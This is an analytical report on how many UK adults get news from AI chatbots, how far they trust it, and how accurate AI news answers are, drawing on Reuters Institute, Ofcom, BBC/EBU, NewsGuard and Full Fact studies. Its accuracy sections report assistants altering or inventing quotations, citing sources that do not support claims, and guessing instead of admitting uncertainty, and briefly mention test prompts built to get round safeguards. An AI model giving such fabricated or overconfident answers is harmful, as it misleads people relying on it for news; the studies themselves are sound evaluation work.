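People don't divide this neatly, and many probably use a chatbot for news two or three times a month. But the table shows roughly how quickly repeat use lowers the monthly total.

There is evidence for both regular and occasional use. Across all its markets, the Reuters Institute classes 38% of people who use chatbots for news as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. News lovers are very interested in the news and follow it at least twice a day, so those who use chatbots for it seem likely to do so most weeks. But the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that most people who use AI for any purpose do so only occasionally. If half of each week's users return every week, which is only a guess, 4% a week becomes about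 11% a month, roughly half of Ofcom's figure.

The 17% ceiling is uncertain because the 4% is rounded and comes from a fairly small sample. The unrounded result could be almost 4.5%, which would raise the ceiling to just under 20%. For a simple random sample of 2,000, the margin of error on 4% is about 0.9 points, so the true weekly figure could be 4.9%, which would make 21% a month just possible. If rounding and sampling error were both at their limits, the ceiling would be between 23% and 24%. The real uncertainty is probably larger. The Institute says it can't calculate a conventional margin of error because its respondents come from online panels, not a random sample of the public.

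Ofcom's own margin is a little over one point, so its true figure might be about 20%.

With these allowances, the longer period could explain the whole gap between the two surveys, but only if almost nobody uses a chatbot for news in more than one week of the same month. If the true weekly figure were 5.4%, the top of the range, and a quarter of users returned every week, monthly reach would be 19%. If half returned, it would be 14%.

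Growth in use doesn't explain the gap between the two surveys' figures, because they took place at almost the same time. The Institute's six weeks of fieldwork fell entirely within Ofcom's five months, and the midpoint of its survey was about three weeks later than Ofcom's. If use was rising that winter, the later timing would have made the Institute's figure slightly higher.

Memory might explain a little of the gap. People asked about the past month often include things they did slightly earlier, an error called telescoping. Someone who asked ChatGPT about the Budget in late November might well have told Ofcom in January that they had done so in the past month. Questions about the past week are prone to the same error, though, so it is hard to say which survey's figure it inflates more.

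### What probably accounts for the rest

Ofcom's figure may be higher because its respondents counted AI search summaries, which the Institute's chatbot figure leaves out. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey of nine countries, including the UK, in which 57% of people had seen or engaged with AI-written search engine answers in the past week. Even if only a small share of UK adults remembered a summary about the news and counted it as AI, that could add several points to Ofcom's total.

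Ofcom's separate figure for ChatGPT is a reason to doubt that this is the main cause. Both surveys should count ChatGPT in the same way because it is a standalone chatbot. Yet Ofcom found that 13% of adults had got news from it in the past month, more than three times the Institute's weekly figure for all chatbots combined.

Estimating ChatGPT's share of the 4% makes the mismatch clearer. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 34% of people across six countries, again including the UK, used a standalone AI system each week and 22% used ChatGPT. If about the same proportion of the UK's weekly chatbot news users (22 out of 34) use ChatGPT, they make up 2.6% of the public. Even if each week's users were entirely different people, the monthly total would be 11%, still below Ofcom's 13%. Ofcom's ChatGPT figure is five times the 2.6% estimate, almost the same multiple as for AI as a whole.

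This estimate uses a ratio based on other countries, an earlier year and AI use in general, so it could easily be out by a third. Some of Ofcom's respondents may also say "ChatGPT" when they mean any AI. But if AI summaries explained most of the gap, the two surveys' figures for ChatGPT should be much closer together, and they don't appear to be. The 8% of adults who told Ofcom they got news from other AI tools but not ChatGPT need not be reading summaries on Google either. ChatGPT accounts for 62% of Ofcom's AI news users and about 65% of weekly AI users in the six countries, so users of Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots could make up most of the rest.

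After the length of the period, the factors that probably matter most are the difference between seeing news and using something for news, and Ofcom's broad definition. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and happens to learn of a hosepipe ban counts under Ofcom's template, but would probably not tell the Institute that they had used a chatbot for news.

The Institute has been studying this problem separately through in-depth interviews about what people consider news, including ten in the UK in late 2025. One interviewee, a 28-year-old woman, already knew that she got some news from Instagram but "didn't realise the extent". A prompt like Ofcom's helps people recall more of the news they only half notice.

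Ofcom's monthly figure for printed newspapers is 33%, compared with 21% in TouchPoints, which gives a rough idea of how much Ofcom's broader question could raise its results. If it raises the figure for AI in the same proportion, the 11% estimated above becomes 17%. Sampling error and a few people counting AI search summaries could account for the remaining four points.

That calculation combines a guess about repeat use with a ratio from a very different medium. People rarely glance at someone else's chatbot the way they might at a headline on someone else's newspaper. On the other hand, sport and celebrities may make up more of what people ask ChatGPT about than of what they remember reading in a newspaper. Still, both surveys could be roughly right if a small group uses chatbots for news every week and a much larger one has come across some news in an AI answer within the past month.

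The 4% figure is the better guide to how many people deliberately and regularly get news from a chatbot, while Ofcom's 21% is closer to the share who have had any recent contact with news through AI.

### Is use for news growing in the UK?

Ofcom can't yet say whether use of AI for news is growing, because it has only one year's figure. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report found no increase in the UK between early 2025 and early 2026. Use was also flat in the USA, France and Germany, while the average across all markets rose from 7% to 10%.

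Use in the UK may have grown slightly despite the finding of "no increase". The Institute doesn't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful, because they could easily be due to chance. That rule is sensible for television, which reaches about half the public, but it can miss a large proportional change in something that reaches 4%. If the true UK figure had risen from 3% to 4%, use would have grown by a third, but two samples of 2,000 people could not reliably detect it. The margin of error on the change would be about 1.2 points, assuming simple random samples. The survey does rule out a jump like those in South Korea, where use doubled to 14%, and Greece, where it doubled to 12%.

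The global rise is much too large to be due to chance in a survey of nearly 100,000 people. According to the Reuters Institute, it came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through search engines, social media and other platforms. The survey's samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English-speakers rather than the whole population, which probably raises the 10% figure a little. But these countries are only four of the 48 markets and can't explain why the UK is so far below the rest.

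A better explanation is that people in the UK have less need for a chatbot to bring them the news. The Institute finds that chatbot use for news is lower in countries where many people go directly to news organisations, and traditional broadcasters and newspapers still dominate news in the UK. Someone who opens the BBC News app every morning already has the headlines and has less reason to ask ChatGPT for them.

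Low use of AI in general doesn't seem to explain the 4 per cent figure. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 adults for its separate study of media habits between 29 September and 28 November 2025, and found that 54% used AI tools for some purpose, up from 31%. Ofcom calls the trend indicative because it changed its method. With a sample that size, chance could explain only a point or two of the 23-point rise, but the new method might explain more.

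### A faster rise across six countries

The Reuters Institute also runs a separate survey about AI, and its results look less flat. The *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) compares weekly use in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the USA with the year before. The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway, but Simon, one of its authors, also gives 2026 averages for the original six countries.

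| Weekly use across the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| AI for getting information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| AI for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Simon calls using AI directly for news "a niche activity", and at 9% it still is. Over two years, AI use for any purpose has grown by 33 percentage points and AI use for news by only six, but both have roughly tripled. In each of the three surveys, about one in six weekly AI users got news from it. That share is least certain for 2024, because the 3% who used AI for news is a rounded figure and could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%.

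In these countries taken together, the use of AI for news has therefore grown about as fast as the use of AI overall. Each new group of AI users seems to have been about as likely as the last to use it for news.

These averages could hide a very different pattern in the UK. If the UK was still at 4% in 2026, the other five countries would need to average 10% to bring the six-country figure to 9%, which is quite possible. The three-point rise in the average is harder to reconcile with the Digital News Report, which found no increase in France, the UK or the USA. Argentina, Denmark and Japan would need to have risen by an average of six points each to produce it.

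Timing may explain part of the difference. The Digital News Report's fieldwork ended in February 2026, and the Institute published the AI survey's results in the autumn, so the AI survey may have recorded growth that came after the earlier fieldwork. The subject of a survey also matters, because someone answering a series of questions about AI has more reason to remember asking ChatGPT about an election than someone working through a list of news sources. For both reasons, the six-country results weaken the assumption that UK use is still flat, but they don't show that it has risen.

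### How AI use can outgrow its use for news

AI can become common without much change in how people get news, as it has in the USA. Simon reports that 49% of Americans now use AI every week and 35% use it to get information. Yet the Digital News Report found no rise in the share who use chatbots for news.

Something similar may have happened in the UK. If 4% of adults used a chatbot for news each week both before and after overall AI use rose from 31% to 54%, the share of AI users doing so would have fallen from about 13% to 7%. Nearly all the new users would have started using AI for other purposes. These percentages come from surveys with different methods and dates, so the calculation is only illustrative.

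Most uses of AI have little to do with news. In the six countries, 24% of people had used it in the past week to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. Asked why they use AI, 64% of people chose getting a faster and easier answer. That is a better reason to ask ChatGPT how to appeal against a parking fine, which might otherwise take half an hour of searching, than to ask it for the headlines, which are already on the front page of every news site.

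People also have to ask a chatbot a question to get news from it, but much of the news is about things they didn't know had happened, such as an earthquake. Chatbots are therefore better suited to follow-up questions, which are already their most common use for news, and people often turn to them after seeing a news alert or a post on Facebook. The Digital News Report's figures fit this. Social media and video networks reach 54% of people for news across its markets, and adding chatbots raises the total only to 56%, so about four in five of the people who use chatbots for news also get it from social media or video.

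People who take up AI later may also care less about the news. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of news lovers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Meanwhile, the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by an average of 13 points across 46 markets since 2021, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) describes the UK's fall as especially notable. Half of the UK public now sometimes or often avoids the news, up four points in a year. Someone who avoids the news but starts using ChatGPT for recipes adds to Ofcom's count of AI users but not to the Institute's 4%.

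Use for news could still grow, as more than four in five news lovers don't use a chatbot for it in a given week. Globally, use rose most among people aged 25 to 34, by four points in a year. Ofcom also found the highest UK use in this age group.

Some growth could also be hard to see because of how people describe what they do. Someone might ask Gemini why petrol has become more expensive and get an answer that covers the war in Iran. In the Institute's surveys, many people would probably call this getting information, a use that has risen from 11% to 38% in two years. Under Ofcom's broad definition, it could count as news.

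People could see more news in AI search summaries without any change in the Institute's chatbot figure. Google began showing more AI answers for developing stories in June 2026, after both surveys had finished, so neither the 4% nor the 21% reflects it.

Ofcom's next survey should give the first UK comparison over time on its broader measure, if the question stays the same. Ofcom says it will keep refining its methods and is exploring "passive monitoring techniques", which record what people do on their devices instead of relying on memory. Such software could show how often someone opens ChatGPT. Ofcom would also need to know what was in the conversation to tell whether they got any news there, and people may be much less willing to share that.

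## Do people trust news from AI?

Most people don't say they trust news from AI, but those who use it trust it far more than those who don't. Ofcom asked people to rate different ways of getting news on trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality. AI services came second from bottom, above only social media and video-sharing platforms. Television, radio and print generally did better than anything online.

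### Ofcom's ratings

The News Report's overview gives this order without the scores. Media Nations includes some trust scores, based on the share of each platform's users who rated it 7 to 10 on a 10-point scale.

| Platform | Users who rate it highly for trust |
|---|---|
| Printed newspapers | 66% |
| Broadcast television | 65% |
| Search engines or AI | 51% |
| Social media and video-sharing platforms | 39% |

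The 51% includes people rating an ordinary Google search, so it isn't a score for AI alone. If Ofcom used the same measure for its ranking, AI scored between 39% and 51%, and search engines scored above 51%. The exact scores depend on how many of the ratings came from AI users. For example, if AI users gave a third of the ratings, and 45% of them rated AI highly, search engines would have scored 54%.

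A score below 7 doesn't necessarily mean distrust. Someone who gives AI a 6 is in the same group as someone who gives it a 1, so the other 49% probably include many people with no strong feelings.

The ratings also come only from people who use each source. Television's score comes from about three-quarters of adults, but AI's would come from the fifth who get news from it. People who strongly distrust AI are likely to avoid it, so its score would leave most of them out. Adults as a whole therefore probably trust AI less than its users' ratings suggest.

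News aggregators had the highest ratings of any online route, and Ofcom points out that they mainly direct people to traditional news providers. A reader of Apple News can see that an article comes from The Times. ChatGPT might use the same article, but the reader gets ChatGPT's wording and perhaps a link. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in Press Gazette, describes a survey that found people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Press Gazette is a trade title whose publisher readers would welcome that result, but the ratings for aggregators are consistent with it.

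Ian Macrae, Ofcom's director of market intelligence, said that audiences are still discerning about which news sources they trust, according to *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (张, 2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua. The ratings support this, but people don't limit themselves to sources they trust. Sixty percent of adults get news from social media and video platforms, and only 39% of those users rate them highly, so more than a third of adults get some of their news from a source they don't rate highly.

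### AI as messenger and AI as author

张 also reports that 56% of UK adults trust news written by AI less than news written by people. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, cites a figure of 57% from Ofcom's separate research on media habits.

Those respondents were comparing two kinds of author, not judging an AI tool as a way to get news. ChatGPT writes its own answers, but the facts in them should mostly come from journalists and other sources. An "AI-written article" suggests that AI has done the journalist's job as well. Someone could, without contradiction, trust ChatGPT to shorten a BBC report but distrust an article with no human author. Someone else might accept an AI-drafted article on company results that a Financial Times editor had checked, but not trust a chatbot to choose its own sources.

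The question is also comparative, so people who trust both kinds of article but prefer the human one count towards the 56%. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) shows that many people have no preference. Among adults who had heard of AI, 52% would trust an article by a person more, 15% would trust one by AI more, and about a third chose neither.

Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a study with the BBC, comes closer to measuring whether people trust AI to relay the news. It found that just over a third of UK adults trust AI to produce accurate summaries.

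People also tend to judge a whole category more harshly than the examples they know. *DNR 2026* (2026), an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports that only 30% of people in the UK trust the news overall, down five points in a year, yet 59% trust the BBC and 57% trust ITV. The same may be true of AI. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that people's trust in AI went mainly to the big brands, with ChatGPT first. A question about "AI-written news" mentions no brand, so people may picture something worse than the app on their own phone.

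People who doubt AI don't necessarily trust journalists much either. Ofcom found that 19% of adults always trust mainstream media to be accurate, while 21% always question it.

### Why do chatbot users trust them more?

The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people across the markets in its Digital News Report trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

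"Users" here must mean the 10% or so who get news from a chatbot each week, because 10% × 44% + 90% × 17% comes to just under 20%. If it meant everyone who uses AI for any purpose, the overall figure would be well above 20%. For every 1,000 people, the results look roughly like this:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
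| Don't use one for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Nearly four in five people who trust news from chatbots (153 out of 197) don't use chatbots for news. More than half of the people who do use chatbots for news don't say they trust them.

The table fits two opposite explanations equally well. Trust may lead to use, in which case the 197 people trusted chatbots all along, and 22% of them started using one for news, compared with 7% of everyone else. Or use may build trust. Suppose 17% of everyone trusted chatbots at the start, and 100 people then began using one for reasons unrelated to trust. Seventeen of them would already have trusted chatbots. If good experiences led 27 of the other 83 to trust chatbots too, the table would be the same.

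The gap could appear without anyone changing their mind. If 200 people try a chatbot and 50 of them trust it, trust among users is 25%. If 100 of the doubters then stop using it, trust among users rises to 50%, because those 100 now count as non-users. Age or enthusiasm for technology could also make some people more likely both to use chatbots and to trust them.

A one-off survey records use and trust at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The Reuters Institute leans towards the view that trust came first. It argues that people have to decide to use a chatbot for news, whereas they often come across news on social media while doing something else, and may keep using social media even if they don't trust it much. As evidence, it shows that chatbot use is higher in countries where people trust chatbots more, and that this relationship is considerably stronger than the one for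 social media.

The Institute measures the strength of the relationship using R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another. R² is the same whichever of the two is treated as the cause, so a high value shows that trust and use are closely related, but not whether trust leads to use or the reverse.

Researchers could question the same people twice to test whether trust leads people to use chatbots for news or use builds trust. If trust comes first, people who trust chatbots in January should be more likely to have started using one by June. If use builds trust, new users' trust should rise between January and June, and by more than that of people who never started. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could pick half of a group of volunteers at random to get news from a chatbot for a month, so that both halves would start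 with similar levels of trust.

Ofcom's surveys over several years are a weaker test of whether using AI builds trust in it. The share of adults who used AI tools rose from 23% to 31% in the two years to 2025, but Ofcom found that people trusted AI no more than before. However, even if using AI made each new user 27 percentage points more likely to trust it (the full gap between 17% and 44%), eight new users in every hundred adults would raise overall trust by only about two points, which the surveys could easily miss.

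If using AI made people trust AI-written news more, the later jump in AI use from 31% to 54% should have raised trust by about six points. Instead, the share who trust AI-written news less than human-written news was 57%, compared with 52% a year earlier. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because Ofcom had changed its method and the 52% covers only adults who had heard of AI. Using ChatGPT every day might also make someone trust ChatGPT without making them any keener on AI-written articles.

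Simon concludes that trust doesn't seem central to why people rely on AI. He reports that only 21% use it because they get more reliable information than from other sources, while 64% want a faster and easier answer. The Institute's June chapter has a different emphasis, but the two are compatible if people need some trust before they will consider a chatbot and then choose it for its speed. Trust and use probably each increase the other, and no published figure shows how large either effect is.

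Simon also reports that in the Institute's nine-country autumn survey, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it, 28 points more than in the Digital News Report. Only small minorities expressed distrust. The two surveys covered different countries and dates, but the gap may have more to do with what respondents had in mind, since it is easier to trust answers to one's own questions than news from chatbots in general.

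Some people who trust AI for news also check its answers. The Reuters Institute asked people who follow links to news stories why they do so. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source.

### How comfortable are people with news made by AI?

In the autumn survey, an average of 12% of people were very or somewhat comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). With some human oversight, the figure rose to 19%. People in all nine countries preferred human involvement, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion.

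That last result makes sense. A reader can check a football score, but the value of an opinion column depends partly on someone holding the opinion.

The small rise from 12% to 19% suggests that having an editor check AI's work isn't enough for most people. Respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey preferred journalists to lead the work and AI to help behind the scenes, for example with editing and translation. They expected that giving AI a bigger role would make news cheaper and faster, but less transparent and less trustworthy.

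The 12% of people who are comfortable with fully AI-made news is consistent with the 72% of AI news users who trust what they get. Only about 9% of people use AI for news each week, so the users who trust it are between 6% and 7% of the public, and all of them could be among the 12%. Comfort also differs from trust. A person might expect an AI-written weather report to be accurate and still dislike the idea because a journalist could lose work.

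Abu-Fadel notes that attitudes to AI-made journalism have changed much less than AI use has. Some readers may accept AI's help more readily in practice than they say they would in surveys. Abu-Fadel used AI to draft her own article, then edited it.

### Does trust show that the answers are accurate?

In the Digital News Report, users were more than two and a half times as likely as non-users to trust AI. Non-users had received few or no recent answers from AI, so their views must come largely from what they have heard about it or from trying it in the past.

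Users have seen plenty of answers, but they can't easily tell which ones are right, because they usually ask about news they don't already know. If ChatGPT gives an old interest rate as today's, the reader will find out only by seeing the right figure somewhere else, and until then the mistake won't reduce their trust.

In Ofcom's research on media habits, 72% of respondents were confident they could judge accuracy online, but that doesn't mean they can. When Ofcom tested whether social media users could spot a fake profile, 25- to 34-year-olds were the most likely to get it wrong, at 17%, despite being very active online. They are also the age group most likely to get news from AI. Spotting a fake profile is a different skill from spotting an error in an AI summary, but the test shows that experience online doesn't always bring better judgement.

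Trust can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. Ofcom found that ratings for printed newspapers rose from six in ten in 2018 to seven in ten in 2025. Newspapers may have become more accurate, or the readers who trusted them least may have stopped reading them and so stopped rating them.

A third of UK adults trust AI to summarise accurately. Checking whether they are right means comparing AI summaries with the original reporting. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union did this in research cited by Ipsos, and found at least one significant error in 45% of AI answers.

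## How accurate are AI answers about the news?

Journalists found at least one significant problem of some kind in 45% of the AI answers they judged for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The most common problem was poor sourcing. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers.

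Those answers date from May and June 2025, and AI companies have released many new models since. Several newer tests exist, but none seems to repeat this one, so the current error rate for everyday news questions is unknown.

### The BBC's test and the larger one that followed

The BBC began with a smaller test of its own in December 2024. Its researchers gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search tool Perplexity access to the BBC's website and asked them about the news. They told the tools to use BBC articles as sources where possible, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. BBC journalists then judged 362 answers.

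According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 51% of the AI answers tested had significant problems. It also reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced a factual error, and that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not that much.

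For the larger study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the same four tools, in 14 languages. The questions were drawn from ones audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters used the free versions because most people do. The BBC's answers came from GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash in Gemini, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model.

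Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added a slant that the source didn't have. On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. The 45% covers answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. Including answers with only milder issues raises the figure to 81%.

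| Tool | Answers judged | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

Gemini makes the average rate of significant problems much higher. Without it, 34% of answers had a significant problem and 18% had a significant sourcing problem. The tools were similarly accurate, each with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

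Except on sourcing, the results depended more on the question than on the tool. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With a different list of 30 questions, the same tools could easily have scored much better or much worse. The hard questions were mostly about fast-moving or disputed stories, which make up a lot of the news.

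### What goes wrong in an answer

The EBU and BBC published examples of errors arising at every step of producing an answer, from the search to the writing and the links.

AI assistants can find the right article and still get its facts wrong. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before judges quashed his murder conviction. According to ChatGPT's answer, Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration. The BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The mistake arose when the model put the events into its own words. It makes the police look slower than they were, and the BBC's journalist thought it would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

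AI answers can present out-of-date facts as current. When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford" and linked to a BBC article from 2006. The error began with the search, which returned a page almost 20 years old, and the model then wrote about it in the present tense.

Old information can also come from a model's training. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope in a test run by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. For part of the answer it linked to Yle's Wikipedia page, which is unrelated to the papacy, so the claim probably came from training data. Copilot made the same mistake, even though its answer also gave the date of Francis's death.

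**Altered quotations.** Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham bin strike quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had told the BBC they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". A language model composes text rather than copying it, so it can paraphrase inside quotation marks as easily as outside them. The same answer contained two other quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

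When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited its explanation to CBC News, but none of the five links it gave went to CBC, so readers couldn't use them to check the attribution. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page.

AI assistants sometimes present opinion as fact. Copilot answered the question "What does NATO do?" by stating that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", without naming Alexandr Vondra, the Czech politician who made that claim in the interview it used as its source. Significant problems of this kind were fairly rare, at 6% of answers. DIGIT reports that reviewers in the BBC's first test found editorialising in more than 10% of answers from Copilot and Gemini, 7% from Perplexity and 3% from ChatGPT.

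Better searching should prevent some of these errors. Researchers at Stanford and other universities tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving the models selected evidence can improve their fact-checking. Good evidence would have fixed the bird flu answer, but not the one about Peter Sullivan, where the model already had the right article.

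### The cost of always answering

A tool could also avoid errors by declining to answer when it isn't sure. The tools in the EBU and BBC study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. OpenAI researchers quoted in the report think language models guess because their training rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty, much as a multiple-choice exam does.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims that are circulating online. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later, they always answered, but repeated the false claims 35% of the time.

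If the chatbots had started answering every question but kept the same error rate as on the questions they answered before, the share of false answers would have risen to 26% (18 ÷ 69). The end of refusals therefore accounts for roughly half of the increase. The rest suggests that the chatbots had also become more likely to repeat a falsehood when they did answer, perhaps because they now searched the web, which contains many falsehoods. Euronews (2025) reports that several chatbots linked to sites in the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda.

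The 35% is not an everyday error rate. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the claim was true, and malicious prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which few people use when asking about the news. Results also varied widely between tools. Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time and Perplexity 47%, while Claude and Gemini did so least often. Gemini's rate was 17%, up from 7% the year before, and Claude's had not changed. Gemini was therefore among the best performers in this test, although it did worst in the EBU's.

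### Problems with the 45%

Part of Gemini's poor result may come from how the broadcasters phrased their questions. They began each one with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely type. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a claim to a source without a link that supported the attribution, often naming the broadcaster that had asked. No other tool did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded to the instruction by naming the broadcaster without using its articles.

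That is still a fault, and the EBU and BBC's toolkit for AI developers lists oversensitivity to a question's wording as a separate error. But this sensitivity means 72% is probably too high an estimate of how often Gemini's sourcing failed people who just asked a question. The instruction could also have improved some answers by steering the tools towards professional journalism and away from Reddit.

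The judges' possible bias is a harder problem. Journalists assessed answers that were supposed to draw on their own outlets' work, and they knew that AI had written the answers. They were well qualified, because someone who covered the Sullivan case will notice a mistake about the order of events that most readers would miss. But their employers compete with AI tools for readers, and the EBU was using the results to press governments for action.

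Much of the evidence doesn't depend on the judges being fair. Francis was dead, for example, and Sharon Graham did not say those words. Other complaints are more a matter of taste. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this a very relevant nuance, but many newspaper editors would have let it through.

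Some newsrooms may also have marked more strictly than others. Germany's DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers it marked, while the BBC found them in 37%, although the BBC's figure includes some extra questions. The AI tools may have done worse with DW's material, or DW's journalists may have been stricter. The broadcasters could have checked this by having outsiders mark a sample of answers without knowing where they came from.

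The study also didn't compare AI answers with human work. If the same journalists had used the same five criteria to mark short news summaries written by people, with no bylines, they would surely have found some missing context and a few misquotations, but probably fewer invented links. Without that comparison, the 45% figure shows that AI answers often fall short of what a public broadcaster considers good journalism, but not how much worse they are than the news people would otherwise have read, some of which comes from social media.

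### Are the answers getting better?

The only repeated measurement of this kind comes from the BBC's own share of the two studies. The proportion of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance could explain a difference of about eight points, so the 14-point fall is probably real.

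The improvement in accuracy is less certain. The rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but chance alone could produce a six-point difference in samples of this size. Most of the fall came from Gemini, which went from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, which is not very surprising, since it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

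For the 2024 UK general election, the Reuters Institute checked 300 chatbot answers, partly against published fact-checks. The institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT was fully correct 78% of the time and another chatbot 83%, while Gemini often declined to answer. One wrong answer gave an old threshold for declaring donations to political parties, which had gone up seven months before the election. These results are close to the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems in 2025, but the questions and marking were different, so they don't show that accuracy stayed the same.

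The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. Until it does, the evidence on newer models comes from tests that cover other subjects or use different scoring methods.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run two tests of AI answers about the news. In the first, it asked several models neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking, just before it published its verdict. Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors in five months. Thirty-three came before the verdict was published, and 27 of those concerned pictures or video, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight, which three of the models identified as real.

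| Model | Wrong in how many of the 33 cases |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

These counts, taken from Full Fact's list of mistakes, suggest that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was by far the worst at this task. They are not error rates, because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions and every question was about something that had already fooled people.

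X didn't reply, but Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for software developers. Google also said that when it tested the same claims on Gemini's website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel, and added that Full Fact had given ChatGPT links to social media posts rather than the images themselves.

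OpenAI's second point is strong, because a model that can't open a link has no way to check what the picture shows. Google's retest is less convincing because Full Fact had already published its articles. Full Fact's own follow-up questions showed that models often corrected their answers once there was a fact-check to find, and all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture were then right. The retest therefore doesn't show how accurate chatbots are on the first day, while a false story is spreading and many people will ask about it.

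Chatbots sometimes gave wrong answers even after a fact-check had been published. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept giving the wrong date for a video of a march. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied he was the mayor.

Full Fact's second test is closer to what people ordinarily ask. Its staff put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they marked the answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026 that appears to cover this test, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

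The results were better than the earlier trial might suggest. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. The old weaknesses remained in milder form. Some answers gave outdated rules as current ones, and several models gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations, so someone in Cardiff could get an answer that was correct for England but not for Wales.

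An American study produced much harsher findings. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

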